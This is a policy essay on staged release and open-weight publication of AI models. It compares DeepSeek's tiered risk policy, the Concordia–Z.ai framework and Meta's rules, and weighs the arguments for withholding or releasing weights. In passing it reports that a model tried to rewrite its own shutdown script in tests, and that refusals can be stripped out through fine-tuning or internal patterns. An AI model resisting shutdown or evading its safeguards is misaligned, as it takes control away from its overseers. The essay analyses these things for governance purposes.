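The first stage follows Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Thinking Machines compares it to responsible disclosure in computer security, where a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits for a fix before telling the public. The analogy works for a single flaw, but a model can find many flaws in many programs, including programs its early users never look at, so fixing everything those users report does not make other software safe.

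As an example of how hosted fine-tuning can help defenders, the essay cites a model that the winners of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fine-tuned to find and repair software flaws. It concedes that customers can get more dangerous behavior out of a model by training it than by prompting it. But the provider keeps the same control as over any hosted model. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. The argument is still sound, because hosted fine-tuning gives users much of what they want from open weights and can be reversed.

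Outsiders with access to a model's internals can run worst-case tests before its weights are published. By studying open weights directly, researchers learned that a model's refusals could depend on a single pattern in its internal activity, or on the first few words of its answer. A developer can let researchers do similar work on its own machines. If it sends them the weights instead, the files could leak, as LLaMA's did after Meta shared them with approved researchers.

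Monitored public access is the closest a developer can get to seeing how people would misuse a model before releasing its weights. The developer can count attempts to write malware or fake invoices and see which ones its filters catch. The count will probably be too low, because a careful criminal who knows that the weights are coming has good reason to wait for a private copy. The developer should therefore give more weight to a burst of misuse at this stage than to a month with little.

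Thinking Machines insists that the stages need not end in publication, and that a model withheld today might become safe to publish as defences improve. It wants the stages to move quickly, since lessons about an old model soon lose their value. The scheme describes what a developer could learn, but Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to advance or what should make the developer pause. It says it will publish stop conditions later.

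### Whom gates and licences bind

A gated download is easy to set up. Hugging Face lets a publisher require users to log in, read the conditions and wait for approval. On a demonstration page named *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, someone reviews each request by hand. Gating restrains people who give their real identity and have something to lose, such as a university post or a security business, but not those who get the file from somebody else.

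Gates therefore suit small groups and short periods. Tse and colleagues mention fingerprints, hidden signals in a model that let its developer trace altered versions back to the original. If a developer gave each recipient a copy with a different fingerprint, it might find out who leaked the file. That could deter a careless recipient, but it would not undo a leak. Fingerprints are also harder to preserve once people can modify the weights.

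A licence covers more people than gated access does, because it also applies to those who get their copy indirectly, but the developer still has to find violators. BLOOM's licence lists prohibited uses, while the GLM-5.3 licence lets nearly everyone do nearly anything with the model. Its one unusual condition applies to businesses that sell access to the model or to fine-tuning and that, together with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. These businesses must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review involves.

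This condition covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments and are easy to find, but not a small hosting company that rents out the model without filters or an individual who runs it at home. GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary open source licence without even this condition. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, also placed an extra condition on large businesses, but only required them to display the model's name.

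A developer could make better use of its licence, which binds hosting companies. Many people will use a large model through such a company because they can't afford the hardware. The licence could require every host, whatever its revenue, to filter requests, keep records and close abusive accounts. Determined criminals would move to a host that ignored the terms, or run the model themselves, so a developer should not count the licence as protection against them when it decides whether to publish the weights.

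### Signs of a poorly designed stage

The clearest sign is that nobody can name a result that would stop the release. A developer can avoid this by writing down a few such results before the stage begins, such as an altered copy completing an attack that no existing open-weight model can. If it chooses them afterwards, it will be tempted to explain away whatever it found, particularly when customers are waiting.

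Another sign is that defenders cannot fix the flaws in time. Four days after GLM-5.3's launch, Z.ai's public register listed 53 of the 2,436 flaws as disclosed. The other 2,383 (98%) were still under embargo, meaning that those who knew the details were keeping them secret while the software's makers worked on fixes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email discussion among open source maintainers, Stanley (2026) writes that the projects he coordinates allow embargoes of at most 90 days, and that a flood of reports already has their processes "bursting at the seams". Under that rule, a flaw reported on 14 August could have stayed secret until 12 November. Z.ai published the weights in August, and anyone who downloaded them could start the same search that had found the flaws.

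Some maintainers doubt that secrecy still helps. Lang (2026), writing from a Red Hat address in the same discussion, supports treating a flaw found by a language model as publicly known, since another person asking a similar question would probably get a similar answer. On this view, attackers with other models may find the flaws before the embargo ends, so waiting 90 days to publish the weights would protect users less than it seems. This is a reason to repair flaws faster, but it doesn't show that two weeks is enough, because volunteers who cannot keep up with private reports will not work faster once more people can find the same flaws.

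A publication date fixed in advance is also a warning sign, because each announcement, countdown and promise to a hosting partner makes a late cancellation more embarrassing. EleutherAI had put itself in this position with GPT-NeoX-20B. A fixed date does help maintainers plan, and it keeps a developer from calling a model "coming soon" for a year while selling hosted access. A developer can keep most of these advantages by announcing the earliest date it might publish and the conditions the model has to meet first, and by telling its partners that the date may slip.

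## Writing the release rule and deciding who approves

A developer that promises to publish a model only under certain conditions needs a release rule that states those conditions and names who decides whether the model has met them. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework to help developers write such rules, and on 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its own. The two documents measure danger differently, and for some models they lead to different decisions about whether to release the weights.

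### The parts of a usable rule

| Part | What the developer writes down | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Each kind of harm it will test for | Nobody tests the area in which the model is dangerous |
| Reference models | Which models it will compare with, and on what date it picks them | It picks whichever rival makes the new model look safest |
| Test conditions | Which safeguards testers remove, what tools they add and how many attempts they allow | A low score may only reflect a weak test |
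| Actions | What it will do after each possible result | A bad result becomes the start of a negotiation |
| Approver | Who can refuse the release | The people who built the model approve it themselves |
| Record | Results, reasons, objections and dates | Nobody can check the decision later |

A rule can stop a release only if its wording leaves little to argue about. A group that promises not to publish models with "unacceptable risk" can still argue over which risks are unacceptable. It would have much less room to change its mind if it wrote, "If a copy trained to comply completes more of our ten network attacks than Kimi K3.1 Pro does, we keep the weights until two named people outside the training team agree to publish." A rule like this could fit on one page, so a volunteer collective could write one too.

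An approver may still have good reason to overrule a score in either direction, for example because the test questions leaked, but should have to give the reason in writing before the weights are released. The rule should also cover unfinished tests. If a missing result counts as a failure, a late report from a biology laboratory delays the release. Without a provision for missing results, the team will be tempted to release the weights before the report arrives.

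### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page summary covers both its hosted services and its downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each needs separate approval, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website does not automatically qualify for download.

The policy has four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and it includes a model copying itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals or seeking power (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

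In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask in order what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They ask the second question because a model that can deceive is not necessarily inclined to, as 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). A reassuring answer to that question matters less for downloadable weights, because anyone who fine-tunes the model can change its inclinations.

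DeepSeek tests every open-weight candidate again with its server-side safeguards switched off, which can change the results substantially. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters, compared with 12% with them.

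DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed ones, and assigns it a tier in each risk area. The model's overall ranking does not affect these tiers, because a model that trails on average may lead in one dangerous skill. The table draws on *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), which gives the fullest account of the tiers.

| Tier | Result in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
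|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; the test without server-side safeguards; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or above them | A red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

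Red lines are outcomes the developer must not let its model make possible. For these, DeepSeek refers to the categories in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, a general guide from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the model's residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned protections. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that, for L3, DeepSeek must keep traceable written records of the safety margin.

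For each danger, evaluators also record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, how much risk the release adds, and how much has built up in total. Recording the total is unusual, and it can help the committee notice when a series of small increases has added up to a large one. However, the policy sets no total at which the committee must refuse a release.

If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), it can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Attackers can usually restore a capability that was removed from a finished model, so DeepSeek should run the same tests on the repaired version before considering the problem solved.

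### What DeepSeek leaves open

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and, according to ChinaTechNews, does not promise to publish the full margin analyses for its most capable models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large a margin needs to be. 程 also names the size of the margin as one of the problems that the policy text does not solve.

The test without safeguards also leaves some safeguards in place. DeepSeek removes the filters on its servers, but not the refusals it trained into the weights. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by training a copy to comply and to do better at biology. A DeepSeek model that refuses most questions about viruses could land in a low tier even though an attacker could get much better answers from it after an afternoon of fine-tuning. DeepSeek could fix this by adding one sentence to the policy.

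The tiers depend on rivals' models, so an unchanged model can move to a different tier. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is L3 in hacking and keeps it private for three months. If a closed competitor releases a better one in the meantime, DeepSeek's model drops to L2 and no longer needs the recorded margin, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. The boundary between L1 and L2 moves in the same way whenever anyone publishes a stronger open-weight model. L1 models do not need a red-line analysis, so one developer's reckless release makes it easier for DeepSeek to publish anything slightly weaker.

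The middle tier, L2, can also disappear when the best open-weight model has already caught up with the closed ones, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on one programming test. Any model that beats it then goes straight into L3. In skills where open models lag far behind, L2 covers everything from a model barely ahead of the best open one to a model just short of the best closed one, and DeepSeek's formal conditions are the same across that range.

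Testers will also have trouble placing the upper boundary. They can test a closed model only with its provider's safeguards in place, so it will score low if it refuses to discuss biology. A low score would put more of DeepSeek's models into L3, which errs on the side of caution, but the boundary would then depend partly on how well a competitor's refusals work.

程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and terms of use cover the harms in all four areas. However, DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Its terms of use can restrain customers of the hosted service but do little to restrain people who download those weights.

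### Zones and factors in the Concordia–Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues sort models by how much risk they carry, not by their rank among rivals. A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk from it, and from the altered versions others will probably make, is broadly acceptable. The developer can then publish the weights with normal documentation. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or hosted access while the developer decides whether to release the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

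Four factors determine where the boundaries lie.

- *Deployment environment* covers where and how people will run the model, and who can oversee them. For open weights this is nearly everywhere, with no central oversight.
- *Threat source* covers who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
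- *Enabling capability* is what the model makes possible. For open weights, evaluators judge it by a worst-case test.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed the fourth, resilience. The same weights can therefore move between zones as resilience changes. A hacking model might belong in the yellow zone while most hospitals take months to install updates, and in the green zone once they take days. Publishing weights can improve resilience by giving defenders better tools, but only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

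The first two factors are the main reason the framework limits open weights more strictly, since releasing weights makes them available to everyone at once, from ordinary users to well-resourced groups.

The framework requires a new evaluation of the affected parts whenever the developer changes the model's training data, later training, design, tools or release method. A change in release method is easy to overlook. For example, a company that tested a model in March for use on its website should not rely on those tests when deciding in June whether to publish the weights.

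The framework gives a developer a better list of considerations than DeepSeek's policy does, but less help in reaching a decision. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement but offer no method for weighing, for example, a stronger model against better-prepared hospitals, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. The framework also leaves each developer to choose who authorises a yellow-zone release.

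### The disagreement over loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their risk analysis because they see "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates these" risks compared with a closed release. A model that tends to resist being shut down has that tendency on its developer's servers too. Tse and colleagues plan to add loss of control if the evidence changes.

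That is a coherent choice for a framework about what openness adds, but Concordia's own test of DeepSeek's model is some evidence against it. If filters reduce attempts to rewrite a shutdown script from 40% to 12%, a copy without them is more likely to make the attempt. A provider can also switch off a hosted model everywhere, but nobody can do that with downloaded copies. A single artificial test of one model does not show that open release makes a real loss of control more likely, and Tse and colleagues may consider such results too unrealistic to count. Testing for loss of control anyway, as DeepSeek does, costs little compared with training the model.

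The framework's own list of risks leaves out loss of control, although its red zone uses the red lines from *Framework 2.0*, which include it. A developer that found its model had crossed that line would have to stop the release, but nothing in the list would prompt the developer to check.

### One model under both rules

In this invented example, a developer wants to publish a model's weights. The scores come from tests without server-side filters, and the second column gives the model's scores after a professional team has fine-tuned it for the task.

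| Risk area and test | New model | After hostile fine-tuning | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks: simulated intrusions completed | 30% | 32% | 26% | 48% |
| Chemical and biological: failed experiments diagnosed | 44% | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Manipulation: listeners persuaded of a falsehood | 12% | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| Loss of control: self-copying tasks completed | 61% | 61% | 50% | 60% |

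DeepSeek's rule uses only the first column and the two reference models. The model is L2 in intrusions because it beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed one. It is L1 in biology and manipulation, and L3 in self-copying, where it scores one point above the best closed model.

Assessors need more information to apply the framework. Suppose they consider the four factors and set early-warning lines at 25% for intrusions, 50% for biology and 25% for manipulation, with the red lines far higher. They judge the model by its scores after fine-tuning, which are above the early-warning lines for intrusions and biology.

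| Risk area | DeepSeek's rule | Concordia–Z.ai framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | L2: publish if the conditions are met and the committee approves | Yellow: restricted or staged release |
| Chemical and biological | L1: publish | Yellow: restricted or staged release |
| Manipulation | L1: publish | Green: publish |
| Loss of control | L3: withhold unless there is a recorded safety margin | Outside the analysis, unless the model crosses a red line |
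| Whole model | Withhold unless there is a recorded safety margin | Restricted or staged release |

DeepSeek's rule is stricter here only because it covers self-copying, which the framework leaves out. If the model had completed 45% of the self-copying tasks instead of 61%, it would have been L1 in that area, and DeepSeek could have published it once the committee approved the hacking result. The framework would still have called for restricted access because of biology. If another developer had also published an open-weight model that completed 35% of the intrusions, DeepSeek's model would have been L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could have released it without asking the committee. Its zone under the framework would have stayed the same until somebody reassessed society's defences.

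The biology result differs because DeepSeek's rule uses the score before fine-tuning and compares it with a rival model's. Fine-tuning the rival too might raise its score to 57% or more, and the new model would then give attackers almost nothing they could not already download. The framework's assessors would still find both models over their warning line.

The L3 rating is uncertain. If the self-copying test has 100 separate tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the two models is about 14 percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily have been a deficit. A developer should decide in advance how to rate near-ties. For weights, the higher tier is the sensible choice because nobody can reverse a release.

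### Rules at Meta and other companies

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by uplift, or how substantially a model would help someone carry out scenarios that Meta thinks could end in catastrophe. The current version covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta applies the same standards to open, hosted and closed releases. This is simple, but it overlooks the possibility that a safeguard making a hosted model acceptable is missing from the download. That is why DeepSeek approves hosted and downloadable releases separately, and why Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for weights.

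Muse Glimmer, the model with 30 billion weights that Meta published in August 2026, shows how the framework works for a small release. Verdict reported that, according to Meta, the model had been assessed for open-weight release in all relevant categories. The model card, reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B* by Unsloth, a company that adapts models for home computers, gives more detail. Meta concluded that the model was not "Frontier AI" under its framework because it was generally weaker than Muse Spark, but assessed it anyway as a precaution. Meta tested the model in chemistry and biology, but for hacking and loss of control it inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model, had received that rating.

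The premise about general ability is sound. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model scored 35 on the testing firm's index, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2. But general weakness does not reliably predict weakness at a particular skill, as Meta's own biology results show. Kimi K3, which has almost a hundred times as many weights, beat Muse Glimmer by 11 points on a virology test (48.0% to 37.0%) but by only 1.7 points on finding errors in laboratory procedures (81.9% to 80.2%). The inference about hacking may well be right, but a direct test would have been more convincing and would have taken little compute for a model this small.

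Meta also found Muse Glimmer weaker than larger open-weight models on every biology and chemistry test in the card, and concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. Under DeepSeek's rule, that result would have put Muse Glimmer at L1 for biology and chemistry.

The other large Western publishers have rules that are less specific to weights. OpenAI used its ordinary "High" threshold for gpt-oss. Under Amazon's October 2025 baseline, which included internet search, a model such as Ergo could seem to add a great deal of risk even if Kimi K3.1 Pro were more dangerous.

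Google's policy of September 2025 paired dangerous levels of capability with standards for protecting the weights against theft. Publishing the weights of a model at such a level would make that protection pointless, so the policy implies, but does not state, a limit on how capable Google's open Gemma models can be. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code commits them to keeping a written safety framework for their most capable models, which would include Mistral's Large 4 if that model counts as carrying systemic risk.

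### Who can refuse

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate models must be organisationally independent of those that manage releases.

That independence is valuable because the evaluators don't answer to people with a launch date to meet. The committee is more mixed, since the people who build and sell the model have seats on it. The published description leaves out how the committee votes and whether its safety members can block a release by themselves. The committee should at least hear from someone whose job does not depend on the launch, but it invites outside experts only "when necessary", which lets insiders decide whether to hear from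 them.

The committee also reviews only models rated L2 or above in at least one of the four areas, so whoever assigns the ratings decides whether the committee sees a model at all. A second evaluator could sign off on each L1 rating, which would take perhaps a day and would catch mistakes that let a model skip review.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter that gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. But SiliconANGLE described Meta as still adopting the structure that would let the board define those criteria.

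Setting criteria is different from deciding on a release, and the order matters. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that the letter came with a promise to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had launched as a closed model only five days earlier. The board may have agreed with the promise, but a board that writes its criteria after the chief executive has announced a release will find it awkward to write any that the model would fail. In September, by contrast, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish its weights, so everyone was still free to say no.

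A small collective can't assemble seven people from seven departments, but it can name two people who can refuse a release. At least one should come from outside the training team, and the upload password should stay with someone who won't use it without written consent from both.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

According to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from having to give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and to companies building on the model. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence without a non-commercial clause or user thresholds.

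Muse Glimmer's Apache licence and DeepSeek's MIT licence should meet that test. Muse Spark Open's licence probably does not, because it requires companies above a certain revenue to enter a separate agreement. Every publisher, exempt or not, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must provide all the documentation, whatever the model's licence. Under the code of practice, the developer must also evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect its systems against intrusion. Meta declined to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

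People who modify a model can acquire duties too. As Tse and colleagues explain, they become its provider if their changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A law office that fine-tunes Ergo on its own contracts would normally fall well short of that threshold, but a company that turned an open model into a specialised tool for finding software flaws might reach it.

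California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and notify the state of serious incidents. The law does not specify what their release rules should say, but it prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

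The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. The six do not include Amazon, Mistral or any of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

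### Checking from outside

Liu doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests. Whether they do is partly easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones. An outside laboratory can download a DeepSeek model and repeat the test without server-side safeguards. It can also download the open-weight model that was strongest on the release date, run both through the same tasks, and see whether an L1 rating was justified. The L3 boundary is harder to check later because providers retire their closed models.

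DeepSeek will state in each model card that it has evaluated the model under the policy. According to 程, the statement must include the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including any from outside evaluators), the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. That is more than most publishers offer, and it gives critics something specific to dispute. In 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but its scope and timing were unknown. DIGITIMES, which relayed the report, cited experts who thought that official caution in Beijing led Chinese companies to keep such information private.

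Outsiders cannot repeat a committee meeting, so someone has to read the minutes to check whether the members approved a release before the upload, and on what grounds. An auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the answer. The developer could also post a cryptographic hash of its decision record on release day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single word in the file produces a different code. DeepSeek, for example, could keep its margin analysis secret for years and still prove later that it had not changed the analysis since release day.

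A record of refused releases would be even more informative. If a developer has applied its rule to twenty models and published all twenty on schedule, a reader cannot tell whether the models were harmless or the rule has no effect. An example of a model that the developer delayed, changed or kept private, with the result that led to the decision, would be better evidence than any statement of principle. When DeepSeek next releases a model, readers can start by checking the model card for the tier in each risk area, the names of the reference models and the dates of the tests. The required statement does not explicitly include any of these, and DeepSeek could add them without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

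## Whether a small increase in risk justifies withholding weights

A developer with good tests and a written rule may find that its model would make some attack succeed slightly more often. It still has to decide whether that increase justifies keeping the weights private, and people who accept the same test results disagree about that.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues acknowledged that open release had greatly benefited software and AI. But they argued that the dangers of some models likely to appear soon could outweigh those benefits, and that developers should keep those models closed, at least at first. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting weights. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to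 act. Both texts predate downloadable models that could write working exploits.

### Huang, Amodei and Lambert

The dispute intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 and news broke that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days after that news, 25 companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. Jensen Huang, chief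 executive of the chip company Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that the world "needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Fortune, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later in a company statement. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

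Nathan Lambert's view is closer to Huang's. As Blanco summarises his position in early October, the lack of serious attacks publicly traced to GLM-5.3 weakens the case for banning open models. Later that month, Lambert began his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) by asking who should control a technology that could become humanity's most powerful tool. That question is more about power than accident rates, which partly explains why the debate is heated even though none of the three men wants a ban.

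All of them have an interest in the outcome. Shepard (2026) points out that open models can raise sales of Nvidia's chips by spreading the use of AI. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the first 25 signers sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do, signed later, so having no closed model to protect can't fully explain the signers' support. Lambert has helped to build open models, and his publication, Interconnects AI, is among the signers. Anthropic makes its money from closed models, so it opposes a ban against its commercial interest, since a ban would remove cheap competitors from the American market. But Amodei also asks for limits on selling chips to China and on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and both would hold back those competitors.

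### The argument for withholding

The argument for restriction has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable model could help somebody do very great harm.
2. Nobody can undo a release.
3. Attackers can remove the safeguards that come with the weights.
4. A developer that waits can still publish later.

If all four hold, a developer should sometimes withhold weights even if it thinks disaster is unlikely. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.1 percentage points. The release would cause an average of 30,000 additional deaths a year, though in most years it would cause none. Few benefits of publishing one more model would justify that many deaths.

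The weakness is that the 0.1 figure is invented. No experiment can distinguish an increase of 0.1 points from one of 0.0001 points, and with the smaller figure the average loss is 30 lives. The conclusion therefore depends on which probability is chosen. Supporters of restriction can answer that ignorance is no reason to assume the low figure. If a developer thinks the two equally likely, the average is still about 15,000 lives, nearly all of it from the high figure. The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument could be made from any frightening story, including a false one, so supporters need to give a reason for taking the high figure seriously. A worst-case test would provide one if the model got past the step at which attackers have usually failed.

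The fact that released weights cannot be recalled is a weaker reason to withhold them than it seems. Scientific papers cannot be recalled either, and the argument depends on whether the harm lasts. The harm from an old model may shrink as software improves and institutions adapt, and hardly anyone now worries about GPT-2. But a published model can also become more dangerous as people train it further and connect it to better tools, and any deaths in the meantime are permanent. How much irreversibility should count therefore depends on how quickly people can defend themselves against the particular threat.

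The letter's signers reply to the point about safeguards that people can breach and misuse closed models too. That is true, but refusals are not a provider's only protection. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe writes that criminals who use a hosted model risk the provider later discovering their techniques, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents for about nine months, until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model that nobody was monitoring. This is an informed opinion not backed by data. If it is right, a refusal rate understates how much protection a closed model gives, because requests that get past the refusals still leave a record.

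Waiting also has drawbacks. A model loses much of its value within a year, and users who need downloadable weights will meanwhile get them from somebody else. Hedlin (2026) fears, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that if the United States abandons open weights, China may supply more dangerous models worldwide. The usual reply is that the benefits of a release can come later, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. This justifies waiting some months if the developer or the defenders have something to do in that time. It is a weak argument for waiting indefinitely, because the benefits would then be lost.

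### The argument for release

The opposing argument has five premises:

1. The release adds little risk.
2. Others will publish an equivalent model anyway.
3. Defenders gain from the weights as well as attackers.
4. Outside research on published weights makes AI safer.
5. Closed access concentrates power in a few companies and governments.

A release often adds little risk, and a developer can partly test how much it adds. But small increases add up over successive releases, and a small increase in the chance of a pandemic may lead to more deaths than a large increase in some minor fraud. Supporters of release fairly reply that if every increase above zero counted, nobody could publish a microbiology textbook. Both sides therefore need a threshold, and it has to be stated in expected harm, not test scores.

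The research premise is strong for open weights in general, since much work on a model's internals is impossible without them. It is weaker for any one dangerous model, because researchers can often study the same phenomenon in a safer model, or study the dangerous one on its developer's machines. Amodei accepts that open weights have many uses, but disputes that they *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop. The best reply is that researchers need the developer's permission to use its machines, and a company may refuse its critics.

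One version of the research argument favours release even if misuse kills many people, on the premise that the greatest danger will come later, from AI powerful enough to escape human control. Suppose that experiments on open weights, and the public alarm that open weights cause, lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in 100,000. That would save 80,000 lives on average, more than the expected deaths over two years from the hypothetical pandemic risk. This calculation also depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure, so anyone who rejects the pandemic calculation as guesswork should reject this one too.

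The argument also stops applying once a model can greatly speed up AI research. Publishing that model's weights would help everyone build more powerful systems sooner, and might raise the danger that the safety research was supposed to lower. The benefit would also shrink if companies gave independent safety researchers deeper access to closed models.

### When others would publish anyway

The premise is true if an equally capable model is already online and just as easy to find and use. Otherwise it is a forecast, and a developer that makes it should be able to say which rival could train such a model, roughly when, and why that rival would release the weights.

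For a lab with a leading closed model, the lag of open-weight models indicates how long withholding the weights would delay public access to similar capabilities. In hacking, the lag is about four to seven months. CAISI found a similar lag in general ability, with GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performing about as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If a developer's model is less capable than the best open-weight model, withholding its weights does not delay access.

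The claim that others will publish anyway is partly a prediction about policy, because the delay before they do can change. Amodei claims that distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips. If so, a closed laboratory shortens the delay whenever it sells access to a new model, and governments could lengthen it by restricting chips or distillation. Amodei's company would profit from such restrictions, but the mechanism is plausible.

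People who argue from this premise seldom mention that it also weakens the case for release. If a replacement is coming within weeks, withholding a model prevents little harm, but it also deprives people of little, because they can wait for the replacement. The case for release then depends on what the model offers that the replacement does not, and small research groups do rather well here. Ai2's models come with their training data and intermediate versions, which Kimi K3.1 Pro does not offer, and they add few dangerous skills. A company publishing the fourth near-copy of a strong hacking model has a weak case by comparison, even if its added risk is also near zero.

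Suppose, as an invented example, that several developers with equally dangerous models all reason this way. The first to publish its weights does 100 units of harm, and later releases do none. Publishing brings a developer 5 units of benefit, whatever the others do. A developer that cares about harm as much as its own benefit will publish if the chance that nobody else does is below 5%. If there are n rivals and each independently publishes with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)^n.

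| Number of rivals | Publishing looks right if each rival's chance of publishing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |

A developer with one rival has reason to publish only if it is nearly certain that the rival will, but with twenty rivals, a modest suspicion of each is enough. If all the developers share that suspicion, they all publish, and each can say afterwards that its own release made no difference. If they all trusted each other, none would publish and everyone would be better off. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect each other to do.

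The more developers who decide separately whether to release a dangerous model, the more likely it is that one of them releases it by mistake. If six well-meaning developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the model safe, the chance that at least one publishes the weights is 47%. Philosophers call this problem, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone, the unilateralist's curse.

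A developer could partly remedy this by promising to withhold models with a certain skill for as long as nobody has published an equivalent. Other developers could check this promise more easily than most promises, because they would see if the weights were released. But the promise would lapse as soon as any developer published such a model, and a developer that doesn't care about the harm has no reason to make one.

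### Who can defend, and how fast

The letter's claim about defence is most plausible in cybersecurity. Saxe (2026) gives more detailed reasons than the letter in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Defenders outnumber attackers, own far more processors, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before anyone uses it. Skilled intruders can already get into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from AI. AI that helps deceive people has been widely available for years without transforming crime.

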